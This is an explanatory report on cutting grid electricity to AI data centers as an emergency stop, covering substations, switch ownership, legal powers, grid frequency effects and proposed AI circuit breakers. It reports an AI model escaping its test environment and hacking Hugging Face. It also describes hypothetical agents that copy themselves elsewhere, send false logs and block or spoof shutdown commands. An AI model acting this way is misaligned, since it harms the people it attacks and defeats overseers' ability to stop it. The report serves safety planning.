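# Cutting Grid Power to AI Data Centers as an Emergency Stop

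## What would it mean to cut power to an AI data center?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. Cutting its power means opening a switch somewhere between the power plants and those computers, so that they stop even if their owner wants to keep them running. No government appears to have tried this against a dangerous AI system. The idea attracts interest because an AI system cannot run without electricity, and most of it comes from outside the company that runs the system.

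People have long answered warnings about dangerous AI by saying that someone could simply unplug it. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the journalist Peter Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that this is probably trivial for a single site ("You literally unplug a cable") but would be almost impossible worldwide. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, raises the usual objections. The strongest models run in corporate data centers, whose owners lose revenue by switching them off, and a capable system would hide its plans until it had copies running elsewhere. No switch would solve the problem of copies, but a government might get around reluctant owners by cutting the power from outside the site.

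In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to halt them. Cutting power to the data center is a fallback if that method fails or the developer refuses to use it.

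### From the power plant to the chip

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, explains that high-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from the power plant to a substation, which lowers the voltage, and local distribution lines carry it from there to houses. A very large data center connects to the transmission system instead of the local lines, according to *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for an association of grid engineers.

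Transformers at the substation lower the voltage from transmission level, typically 115,000 volts or more, to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts, and cables carry the power through the site. Closer to the computers, more transformers lower the voltage to roughly 400 or 480 volts. In most designs, the current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries supply power in the first moments of an outage. Inside each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts. Converters next to the chips lower that to less than 1 volt.

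So many steps are needed because chips work at low voltage, while wires waste less power at high voltage. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. A 345,000-volt three-phase line carries a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) with a current of about 1,700 amperes. At 480 volts, the same power requires 1.2 million amperes, so the site has to split it among thousands of parallel branches. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, calculate that one rack drawing 1 MW would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Today's racks are already near the limit of what 48-volt distribution handles well, so Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, proposed an 800-volt design in 2025, described in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026).

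That change would rearrange the inside of the building but leave its grid connection in place. The high-voltage end matters most to anyone trying to stop a whole campus from outside, because a handful of switches there carry all the power, while the thousands of breakers further in are inside the operator's buildings. Some data center companies also own the substation, so they may control the high-voltage switches too.

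One of Nvidia's Rubin processors draws up to 1,800 watts, about as much as a hair dryer, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate reported by TechRadar. A rack of 72 processors from the previous generation uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. At 120 kW a rack, a gigawatt would power about 8,300 racks, or about 600,000 processors.

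A single building now draws around 100 MW. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimated that the Texas campus had 421 MW of computing equipment, when Epoch could not yet confirm that four of its eight buildings were running. If the other four shared the load equally, each drew about 105 MW. By November, Epoch's estimate for the campus had almost doubled to 824 MW.

Abilene is only third in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, leads with about 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company, follows with 946 MW. The city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. These numbers need some care:

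- They count computing equipment only. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at a site like New Carlisle, by Epoch's default assumption, which would bring its full demand to around 1,240 MW.
- They are estimates. Epoch reckons that about 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle.
- They measure what a site can draw, and on a given day it may draw less.

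The sites are also growing quickly. In a separate count by Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest operating site, ranked by computing capacity, has doubled about every seven months since late summer 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028 if construction goes to plan.

### Who runs the US grid

The utility, the company or public agency that owns the local wires and serves the customer, usually has the most direct control over the power supply. Its crews and control room operators physically connect and disconnect customers. Most Americans buy power from investor-owned utilities, but cities and customer cooperatives run many others, and the federal government owns a few large power authorities, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, according to a University of Washington brief on electricity infrastructure.

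In much of the country, a regional grid operator keeps electricity supply and demand equal from moment to moment, because a mismatch that lasts more than a short time damages equipment and can bring the system down. PJM does this for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas. A grid operator usually owns no wires, so when it needs to disconnect customers, it instructs the utilities to open the switches. Parts of the South and West have no regional operator, and large utilities there balance their own areas.

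Electricity regulation is divided between retail and wholesale. A state utility commission regulates a utility's retail service, including the price, the terms, the grounds for cutting off a customer, and the order in which customers lose power in a shortage. City-owned utilities and cooperatives often fall outside its authority. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales between power companies, and approves the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage system. Most of FERC's authority over rates does not extend to ERCOT, whose grid lies entirely within Texas.

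The Department of Energy (DOE) has little to do with daily grid operations, but section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order temporary changes in the generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency.

These bodies can do their ordinary work without knowing what a customer computes. A utility knows how much power a customer draws at a substation, but not whether that power goes to a chatbot, a bank's records or an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control.

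### Curtailment, load shedding and disconnection

People who talk about cutting power to a data center may have any of three quite different actions in mind.

Curtailment is an instruction to a customer to reduce its own draw from the grid, in part or in full. Grid operators like it because the grid runs short for only a few hours a year, and a data center that draws less during those hours can connect without waiting for new lines and power plants. Song and colleagues cite an analysis in which curtailment of 0.25% would make room for 76 gigawatts of new demand in the United States, about a tenth of the national peak. Of the nine grid operators they compare in North America, Europe and Japan, six already use such arrangements for large loads, and the other three are planning or discussing them. One of those three, PJM, published its Connect and Manage plan in January 2026. Under the plan,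 a data center that brings no power plant of its own could connect before the grid upgrades are ready, but would face curtailment when supply is tight.

Curtailment is weak as an emergency stop because it depends on the cooperation of the data center's operator, and the stop matters most when the operator cannot or will not cooperate. An operator can also technically comply while keeping every computer running, by switching to its own generators.

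In load shedding, a utility disconnects customers without asking them, to keep the grid from collapsing. This happens at Energy Emergency Alert 3, the highest alert level for a US power shortage. In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies across Texas, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to shed as much as 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days. A load-shedding order lasts only as long as the shortage and specifies how much demand to cut, while the utility's plans determine which customers lose power.

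Permanent disconnection ends service to one customer, whatever the state of the grid. For example, when a shop stops paying its bills, the utility sends the notices that state rules require, waits for the required period, and then switches off the supply. The effect of disconnection comes closest to what an AI emergency would call for, because it singles out one site and lasts until someone decides otherwise. However, it is normally used for problems like unpaid bills, and the notice period makes it slow.

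### Training and serving

The effect of a power cut also depends on what the computers are doing. Training produces a model, often on one very large cluster over weeks or months. Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and its best guess in late 2025 was that companies would keep training each model mainly at a single location for another two years. A training run is therefore one large, visible target. Cutting its power stops the run but doesn't erase the work already saved. Meier and colleagues describe how AI training centers regularly save snapshots of their work, called checkpoints, so that after an outage the operator can resume from the last one and lose only the progress made since.

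Serving means running a finished model to answer requests or to act as an agent. It needs much less hardware per copy than training does. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could serve a given model are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it. The agents behind the alarm of summer 2026 were models already being served, and they were acting on other people's networks, so a gigawatt campus may be the wrong place to cut power in response to a threat of that kind.

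A campus may also serve more than one purpose, since operators can divide it among several customers. Switching off power at the substation stops all of their computers together. Epoch notes that after construction, outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers.

### Powers written for shortages

Suppose that on a mild April afternoon, when PJM has power to spare, an AI agent running on a large data center campus in its region has broken into the networks of several hospitals. The company hosting the agent does not answer, or disputes that its agent is responsible. PJM's load-shedding procedures begin with a power shortage, so they would not apply. The campus may have a contract that lets the utility interrupt its service, but such contracts usually allow this only under specified grid conditions. The Energy Secretary has emergency authority, but Congress wrote it in 1935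 with war, surging demand and scarce supply in mind, and lawyers could argue for a long time over whether its catch-all wording covers a dangerous computer. Dropping a gigawatt of demand without warning would also disturb a grid that had been running well.

The same difficulty arises with nearly every existing legal power over the electricity supply. These powers were written to protect the grid from shortages, but in an AI emergency electricity is plentiful and the harm comes from what one customer does with it. Some of the powers may cover that situation, depending on how each is worded.

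For a cut to work as an emergency stop, four things have to be true at the same moment:

1. Someone knows the site. Large campuses are hard to hide, because their cooling equipment stands outdoors and shows up in satellite images. Epoch admits that data centers below 100 MW are harder to find, however, and knowing the building is a different matter from knowing that the dangerous system is running in it.
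2. Someone may lawfully order the cut, on grounds that cover the case and fast enough to matter.
3. A switch exists that isolates the site, and the person whose hand is on it will open it. That person may work for a utility worried about liability, or for the data center itself.
4. The site has no substitute supply. Many do. Epoch describes companies that connect to the grid and build their own power plants for the same data center, with diesel generators behind both. The plans for one of Anthropic's sites list 238 of those generators.

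## Where is the switch, and who can open it?

Electricity reaches a large campus through a series of switches, and more than one company may own them. For an emergency stop, the most useful switches are the ones a utility can open without help from the data center's staff. Colgan and colleagues rank cutting power at the grid last among six responses to an out-of-control AI system, after a shutdown by the data center's operator, so the staff may be unavailable to help by the time a utility has to act.

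### Four places to cut

A circuit breaker can interrupt the full current of a campus, usually in a fraction of a second. A disconnect switch usually cannot do that safely, so operators open it after the breaker has stopped the current. Opening the switch leaves a visible gap in the metal.

A typical large campus has these devices at four points between the grid and the computers:

| Point | Usual owner | What a cut there stops |
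|---|---|---|
| Far ends of the transmission lines that feed the campus | Utility | The campus and any other customer on those lines |
| Switching station beside the campus | Utility | The whole campus |
| Site substation, where transformers lower the voltage | Utility or data center company | The campus, or the part behind one transformer |
| Feeders, the cables from the substation to the buildings | Usually the owner of the substation | One building or part of one |

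Dominion Energy Virginia supplies much of Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. According to its *Facility Interconnection Requirements* (2026), the company prefers to connect loads above 100 MW at 230,000 volts and keeps its 500,000-volt lines for moving power in bulk. At the switching station, the customer connects through a ring bus, a loop of three or four breakers with the transmission lines and the customer's transformers attached between them.

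A three-breaker ring connects two lines and one transformer. To drop the customer, the utility opens the breakers on either side of the transformer, and the third breaker keeps the two lines joined. A customer with two transformers has a four-breaker ring. If lines and transformers alternate around that ring, the utility has to open all four breakers to drop both transformers. That also breaks the path between the two lines until someone isolates the transformers and closes the ring again.

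Utilities build rings for reliability. If one transmission line fails, the campus still gets power from the other, so anyone cutting the power has to open every path into the site.

### Who owns the substation

In one common arrangement, the utility owns the substation and sells power to the data center at the lower voltage. The utility's control room can then open the breakers on individual feeders as well as the main ones. This gives the utility the most precise control, because it may be able to cut power to one building while leaving the rest of the campus running.

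In the other pattern, the data center company owns the substation and takes power at transmission voltage. Dominion's diagrams for loads of 100 MW or more show this arrangement, with a Dominion-owned station next to customer-owned transformers. The customer also owns the breakers, protection and controls at its own facility under *Requirements for Connection of New Facilities or Changes to Existing Facilities* (2025) from American Electric Power (AEP), whose lines run through parts of Texas, the Midwest and other regions.

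The boundary between the two owners can be a single terminal. For one power plant project in Virginia, a study that PJM published puts it on a 115,000-volt disconnect switch inside Dominion's station, by the shared fence.

A company that owns its substation controls the switches inside it, but the utility still controls the breakers outside the fence and can cut off the whole site without entering it. The utility cannot cut power to individual buildings, however, so on a campus with several customers, cutting off one would cut off the others too.

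Smaller sites, which are often the ones that serve models, may be harder to disconnect in an emergency. For loads below 100 MW within a mile of a transmission line, Dominion Energy Virginia may run a branch from the line and install its protective equipment at the customer's facility. The nearest switch the utility owns could then be on the customer's property. Opening the line at its far ends instead would also cut off any other customers on it. AEP requires circuit breakers only for connections at 200,000 volts or more. Below that, the utility's nearest device may be a disconnect switch, and a breaker further up the line would have to interrupt the current first.

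### Opening the switch and keeping it open

Utilities operate most of this equipment from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which lets staff monitor and switch equipment many miles away. AEP requires at least motor-operated switches under SCADA control for new connections, with exceptions such as temporary service. Many sites therefore already have the hardware to cut power remotely.

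Opening a breaker this way takes seconds, but deciding to open it could take much longer. Dominion Energy Virginia allows only trained operators to switch equipment, under a dispatcher's direction, and operates its connections under PJM's procedures. A dispatcher asked to disconnect a gigawatt customer while the grid was running normally would probably call PJM first.

Dominion's definition of an emergency condition includes any situation that the utility or the customer judges is about to endanger life or property. An AI agent attacking hospitals might fit this definition. But the company's section on emergency communications only requires each side to notify the other promptly when an emergency may affect the equipment, and this duty does not give the utility permission to disconnect the customer.

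If the remote link fails, or the utility no longer trusts it, a crew can drive to the station and operate the breaker there. This is slower, but it doesn't depend on the control network. The crew would normally have its own access, since AEP requires customers to sign the documents it needs to reach the connection equipment. However, Dominion's station may stand on land the customer has set aside for it, so a hostile operator might be able to block the road.

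Once the breaker is open, the crew can open the disconnect switch behind it and lock it in that position. Workers routinely do this so that nobody can turn the power back on while they repair a line. Dominion and its customers must agree on these locking and tagging procedures. AEP Ohio (2026) requires a lockable switch with a visible gap between its grid and any customer-owned generators. That rule covers generators, but the same kind of switch can isolate a data center. A remote command cannot remove a padlock, so the lock also protects against someone who has broken into the control room's computers.

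The utility also controls when the power comes back, as long as it owns the switch and holds the key. For customers with generators that run in parallel with the grid, Dominion Energy Virginia keeps control of the breaker between the generators and the grid, will not let it close while the customer's side is live, and requires approval before the customer reconnects. For an ordinary load, the utility has the same control if it owns the station and directs the switching. A campus can still run on its own generators while the utility's switch is open.

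Utilities normally restore power once the electrical problem is over, but an AI emergency would need a different test. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that a government should keep each measure against a hostile AI system in place until it has verified that the threat is gone. If the power returns too soon, the system may start again. He suggests disconnecting the networks before restoring electricity, so that the computers come back without outside connections, then restarting them in a restricted mode for inspection. A utility cannot judge whether the threat is gone, so an order to cut the power would also need to name the person who can end it.

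### What the public record shows about three sites

Virginia has some of the best documentation, because utilities there apply to the state commission before building major transmission lines. In one application, Dominion Energy Virginia asked to build transmission facilities for a data center that buys its electricity from Rappahannock Electric Cooperative (REC). Dominion owns the transmission system, so an official who wanted to stop this site might have to deal with both utilities. The application's opening pages call the data center only "REC Customer", so even a public filing can leave out the name an official would need.

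The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is much more famous, but its grid connection is harder to pin down. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* puts its expected peak demand at 1.2 gigawatts. Planning a cutoff would also require knowing how many lines feed the site, their voltage, and who owns the substation, but published descriptions tend to focus on size and cost. Abilene is in AEP's Texas territory. If the campus connects to AEP's lines at 200,000 volts or more, as its size would suggest, AEP's rules would require circuit breakers there.

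Memphis's city-owned utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, buys the electricity it distributes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power authority. Cutting grid power to xAI's Colossus site would therefore probably involve both. Press coverage has focused on the equipment xAI runs itself. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* cites one unnamed person who described gas turbines and batteries at the site, so the utility's breaker might control only part of the supply.

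Some of this information is not public. FERC restricts access to detailed engineering information about critical grid equipment, because diagrams that would help an official cut power to a data center would also help a saboteur. The utility and the grid operator have the diagrams, so a government with the right legal authority could get them. It would be much better to do this before an emergency than during one.

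### Purpose-built cut-offs

Some people want a switch designed for AI emergencies rather than one that already exists on the grid. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) calls for mechanical breakers with no internet connection at every large data center, internet provider, mobile carrier and major network switch. Once a week, at the same moment worldwide, each breaker would cut the power unless a human operator there had acted in the previous three hours to keep it on. Rosenfeld would start with software switches protected by cryptography while engineers built the hardware, and an international body would set the standards.

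Rosenfeld presents this as an alternative to kill switches that leave the choice of target to governments or AI companies. He also hopes that an AI system would hesitate to harm people if it needed them to keep it switched on by hand every week. He admits that people might fail to notice an emergency, and that an AI system with robotic bodies could keep its own power on.

I would add: 

the proposal suits a site whose staff have lost control better than one whose owner refuses to stop. The person holding the breaker in would work for the data center, and could go on doing so every week. An emergency that began just after the staff had acted could also run for more than seven days before the next cut. And the breaker would have to sit between the backup generators and the computers.

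Gruetzemacher addresses a different danger, an AI system that has taken over the energy infrastructure. He proposes that all large-scale power generation and distribution keep a rapid shutdown that humans control physically and that no cyberattack alone could bypass. Restarting would require two people to prove their identity in person. He offers this as an example for experts to refine and does not give an engineering design.

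The two proposals also set different thresholds for cutting power. A widespread power shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently. He puts stopping a single data center in his mildest class of response. Texas's 2025 law already requires disconnection equipment at new large loads, but it is meant to manage power shortages.

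### Could someone else use the switch?

A switch that lets a government stop a data center could also let an attacker stop it. In December 2015, hackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. A system that could disconnect every large AI campus in the United States would be a more valuable target. The damage could also spread beyond the data centers. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* blamed one data center's disconnection from the PJM grid for flickering lights from Washington to Chicago.

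The AI system might be the attacker. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that gains access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities, and sends its owner false logs. They warn that an AI system could compromise the computers that would carry a shutdown order. It might block the command or make a closed breaker appear open to the dispatcher.

A government could misuse the switch too, for example by threatening a company that had criticized it. Opponents of the AI Kill Switch Act have claimed that a kill switch would cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, as in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. The Act, however, concerns the AI systems themselves rather than the grid.

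One reply is that utilities already have remotely operated breakers, so using them for AI emergencies would add little new equipment to attack. This is fair as long as the utility keeps control, but it would be less convincing if a government built a single system that could open all the breakers at once.

Another option is to keep the switch offline, as Rosenfeld and Gruetzemacher both propose. The Ukrainian distributors restored power within hours by sending crews to operate the equipment by hand, so manual control can work when the computers are compromised. It is slower, though, because someone has to travel to the station. An hour's delay may be acceptable for a single campus, but it may be far too long against an agent that can copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

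Gruetzemacher wants automatic breakers to disconnect by default if anyone tampers with them, so that an AI system cannot protect itself by breaking the mechanism. But an attacker could then take the data center offline just by damaging the switch. Gruetzemacher accepts that false alarms make automatic breakers a poor fit for widespread shutdowns. A mistaken cut at a single site would be expensive for the owner but much less dangerous for everyone else than a widespread one.

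Officials could avoid most of these problems by telephoning the utility's dispatcher, who would have a crew open and lock the utility's own switch. This needs no new hardware and leaves no remote command for an attacker to send. The weak point is the call, because a capable AI system could imitate an official's voice. The dispatcher would need a way to check the caller, such as ringing back on a number agreed in advance. Dominion Energy Virginia already expects to exchange emergency telephone numbers with each customer before connecting it, and utilities could do the same with the officials who can order a cut.

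## What happens to the grid when a gigawatt of demand disappears?

If a utility opens the breakers on a data center campus that is drawing a gigawatt, power plants briefly keep producing that gigawatt with nobody to use it. Grid engineers have spent decades preparing for the opposite problem, the sudden failure of a large power plant, and much less time on this one.

### Why too much power is a problem

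The current on an American grid alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). This frequency depends on how fast the grid's generators spin. When demand falls but the power driving the generators stays the same, the extra energy makes them spin faster, and the frequency rises across the whole connected grid.

Most large plants have a governor, a controller that lowers the plant's output when the frequency rises. This is usually enough, but a plant already running at its minimum output can't go lower, according to Power Magazine. If the frequency keeps rising, protective relays disconnect plants to prevent turbine damage. If too many plants disconnect at once, the surplus becomes a shortage, and utilities may have to cut power to some customers.

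Voltage also rises, mostly near the lost demand. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a transmission line, and utilities install capacitor banks to raise it again. When the current suddenly drops, the capacitors keep raising the voltage and it goes too high. High voltage can damage equipment. It can also cause other data centers to disconnect from the grid, because their protection systems switch to backup power when voltage is abnormal.

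### How far would the frequency move?

Two formulas give a first estimate. The first covers the opening seconds, before any plant has reacted:

RoCoF = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × E)

RoCoF is the initial rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second. ΔP is the lost demand in gigawatts (GW), f₀ is the normal frequency of 60 Hz, and E is the energy stored in all the machines spinning on the grid, in gigawatt-seconds. *Navigating the Grid's Perfect Storm* (Sun, 2025) compares this stored energy, called inertia, to a shock absorber. The equation includes a 2 because stored energy grows with the square of speed, so a generator spinning 1% faster stores about 2% more energy.

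The second formula gives the point where the frequency settles once the governors have acted:

Δf = ΔP / β

Δf is how far the frequency is from 60 Hz, and β is the grid's frequency response, or how many megawatts plants and remaining customers adjust by for each hertz of change. Much of β comes from the governors. At a common setting, 5% droop, a plant cuts its output by a tenth of its capacity when the frequency rises by 0.3 Hz. The formula holds only while the plants have room to reduce their output.

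ERCOT's *Evaluation of Voltage Ride Through Requirement* (2026) gives values of about 174 and 201 gigawatt-seconds for the stored energy in the Texas grid. With the lower value, losing 1 GW of demand raises the frequency at a rate of 1 × 60 / (2 × 174), or 0.17 Hz per second.

*ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes several faults (short circuits) near Odessa at 3:50 a.m. on December 7, 2022, that caused the Texas grid to lose about 1,600 MW of demand. Two generators totaling 112 MW also tripped, leaving a surplus of about 1,490 MW, and the frequency spiked from its normal 60 Hz to 60.235 Hz. Dividing the surplus by the 0.235 Hz rise gives a frequency response of roughly 6,300 MW per hertz. This is a cautious value because it uses the peak frequency, and the frequency would settle somewhat lower. The grid's response to failures of large power plants has also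 improved since then, according to Texas RE, which monitors reliability there.

The Eastern Interconnection is the synchronized grid that covers most of the country east of the Rockies, including PJM. Two sudden losses of data center demand in Virginia, described below, imply a response of 32,000 to 41,000 MW per hertz, assuming the frequency was near 60 Hz beforehand. For the interconnection's stored energy, the table uses a rough estimate for PJM alone, which was supplying about 100 GW on the morning of the larger event. At 3 gigawatt-seconds per gigawatt, which is on the low side for a fleet with so many nuclear, coal and gas units, that comes to about 300 gigawatt-seconds. Both choices make the table overstate the initial rise in frequency, perhaps several times over.

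| Sudden loss | Texas: initial rise | Texas: settles near | East: initial rise | East: settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 0.15–0.17 Hz per second | 60.16 Hz | under 0.1 Hz per second | 60.02–60.03 Hz |
| 5 GW | 0.75–0.86 Hz per second | 60.79 Hz | under 0.5 Hz per second | 60.12–60.16 Hz |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards that FERC approves, and one of them limits when a power plant may disconnect itself. In Texas, a plant's frequency relays must leave it connected indefinitely below 60.6 Hz and for at least nine minutes between 60.6 and 61.6 Hz. On the eastern grid, the time limit begins at 60.5 Hz, where the plant must stay connected for about ten minutes, and it shortens as the frequency rises. On both grids, a plant may disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz.

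Losing one gigawatt on either grid, or five in the East, stays well inside these limits. Losing five in Texas would push the frequency past 60.6 Hz. At the initial rate, that would take about 0.7 seconds if nothing responded. Batteries can react that fast, but turbines generally can't. The frequency might still come back down before the nine minutes ran out, but only if enough plants had room to cut their output.

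### Virginia, July 10, 2024

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the best-documented case of data center demand disappearing from a grid, which happened in Northern Virginia. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent fault. Equipment at each end of the line automatically tried to restore it three times, and each attempt reconnected the line to the fault. The first attempts at the two ends coincided and the rest were staggered, so the area had six faults in 82 seconds, counting the original.

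Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the utility's protection systems cleared all of them as designed. During the faults, nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. The data centers' own controls, rather than the utility, disconnected this load by moving the computers to backup power.

After a short voltage dip, most data centers return from their batteries to grid power within moments. Some also count the dips, and three within a minute typically make the site switch to backup and stay there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment and stayed off for hours.

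The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it. NERC concluded that neither rise had threatened the grid but warned that the risk would increase as data centers grow.

For the grid, this was close to an instant emergency cut of one and a half gigawatt-scale campuses with no warning. A deliberate cut wouldn't produce the deep voltage dips that set off the counting schemes, because opening a breaker on a healthy line causes no short circuit, but it would still cause the voltage rise afterwards.

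### Bigger losses, and two alerts

A similar event removed about 1,500 MW of demand in the same area on February 17, 2025. In the next one, at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230,000-volt line, probably because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 MW moved to backup power, the largest such loss PJM has recorded. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute.

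The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Much of the surplus flowed to neighboring grids, with PJM's exports rising by about 3,200 MW in half a minute. PJM ordered power plants to produce less and was back within its permitted imbalance in nine minutes; the limit is 30 minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

The loss came in two waves. PJM reports that 2,970 MW disconnected first and that the resulting high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. A utility that cut off one campus in Northern Virginia could therefore cause some neighboring data centers to disconnect too. Those data centers would run on their own generators, so their customers might notice nothing, but the grid would lose more demand than the utility intended.

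According to Dominion's preliminary findings, published alongside Wharton's slides, one data center fed power back into the damaged line during the event. A crew sent to cut off a campus with generators therefore can't assume that the line is dead just because the utility's end is open. The locked, visible gap that utilities already require for customer-owned generators both enforces the cut and protects the crew.

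NERC has responded with two alerts. The first, issued in September 2025, was a Level 2 alert, which recommends good practice. NERC concluded from the replies that most companies lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. On May 4, 2026, it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier draft, NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026), acknowledges that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses.

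The second alert lists seven "Essential Actions" for utilities and grid operators, who had until August 3 to answer 33 questions about them. Despite the name, these actions are voluntary. NERC cannot penalize a company for ignoring them, according to *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. PJM expects that set to leave out the rule that matters most here, which would require a minimum ability to stay connected through voltage and frequency disturbances. That rule should follow in 2027. Until then, utilities in most of the country have no national standard they can use to predict which neighboring data centers would stay connected if they cut one off.

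### The Texas limit

ERCOT judges that the Texas grid can lose up to 3,200 MW of demand at once before its frequency is at risk of becoming unstable. By the rough arithmetic above, a loss that size would raise the frequency to about 60.5 Hz, just short of the level at which Texas plants may begin to disconnect.

The amount of lost demand the grid can absorb depends on conditions at the time. ERCOT based its original estimate on a bad moment from its records, 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, according to its *FAQ* (2025). The plants then running had unusually little room to reduce their output. The grid's stored energy was only moderately low, because the hours with the least of it tend to have plenty of wind and solar power, which operators can easily turn down. ERCOT's threshold in 2025 was 2,600 MW, and the newer one is 3,200 MW. On a windy afternoon the grid could probably absorb more than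 either.

ERCOT then tested which sites might disconnect together after a single fault. It modeled about 20 GW of large loads and simulated short circuits at 147 places on the 345,000-volt and 138,000-volt systems. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) identifies four groups, two in West Texas and two in the north of the state, that could each drop between 5,438 and 5,957 MW. These are worst cases in which every site draws its full approved power, and no group yet draws as much as 3,200 MW. ERCOT warned companies in June that it may have to cap the use of any group that does (*Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads*, 2026).

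Since August 1, 2026, a rule has required large computing loads to stay connected through brief voltage dips. In the version ERCOT (2026) presented to engineers, a site must restore at least 90% of its demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Most existing sites and many that will connect soon are exempt. Where the rule applies, it also helps with an emergency cut, because fewer neighboring sites would disconnect unexpectedly, leaving more of the 3,200 MW for the deliberate cut.

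The Stargate site in Abilene, with an expected peak of 1.2 GW, would use well under half of the limit, leaving 2 GW for anything else that fails at the same moment. Cheng does the same subtraction in a preliminary example. If a fault would directly disconnect one large site, ERCOT would lower the amount it allows for the vulnerable sites around it by that site's load. A dispatcher planning a deliberate cut could use almost the same method, checking how much the vulnerable sites nearby are drawing and reducing it first if the total is too high.

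Another Texas rule makes a staged cut easier. New projects may not connect in a way that lets one ordinary equipment failure disconnect more than 1,000 MW, according to *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, 2026). The rule covers projects that submitted their connection studies on or after June 1, 2025. A covered campus larger than 1,000 MW should therefore connect in at least two separable parts, which a utility could disconnect one after the other.

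A load's location can matter as much as its size. Large loads in West Texas use power that would otherwise travel east over a limited set of lines. If that demand vanishes, more power flows onto those lines and can immediately exceed their safe limit. *Engaging with Large Loads*, from ESIG, the association of grid engineers that also published Meier and colleagues' report, says that ERCOT has already lowered some line limits to allow for this. Before cutting a campus there, ERCOT would probably want to turn down nearby wind and solar farms.

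### Instant cut or gradual ramp?

The gentler alternative is to lower the campus's demand step by step while power plants reduce their output to match. ESIG's *Integrating Large Loads Performance Requirements* includes ramp rates among the conditions utilities should set for large customers, but no standard rate exists for shutting down an AI data center. Dividing the surplus in a past event by the time the grid took to recover gives an idea of the average rate that grid can manage. Lowering demand at that rate should keep the frequency near normal throughout.

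| Rate | Where it comes from | 1 GW takes | 5 GW takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 440 MW a minute | PJM, July 2026 | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| About 375 MW a minute | PJM, July 2024 | 3 minutes | 13 minutes |
| About 120 MW a minute | Texas, December 2022 | 8 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 MW a minute | A cautious assumption | 20 minutes | 100 minutes |

These rates are approximate. In 2026, PJM took nine minutes to return to its permitted range, which is a little short of full balance. The Texas operators were dealing with damaged lines at four in the morning, and the state has added many batteries since.

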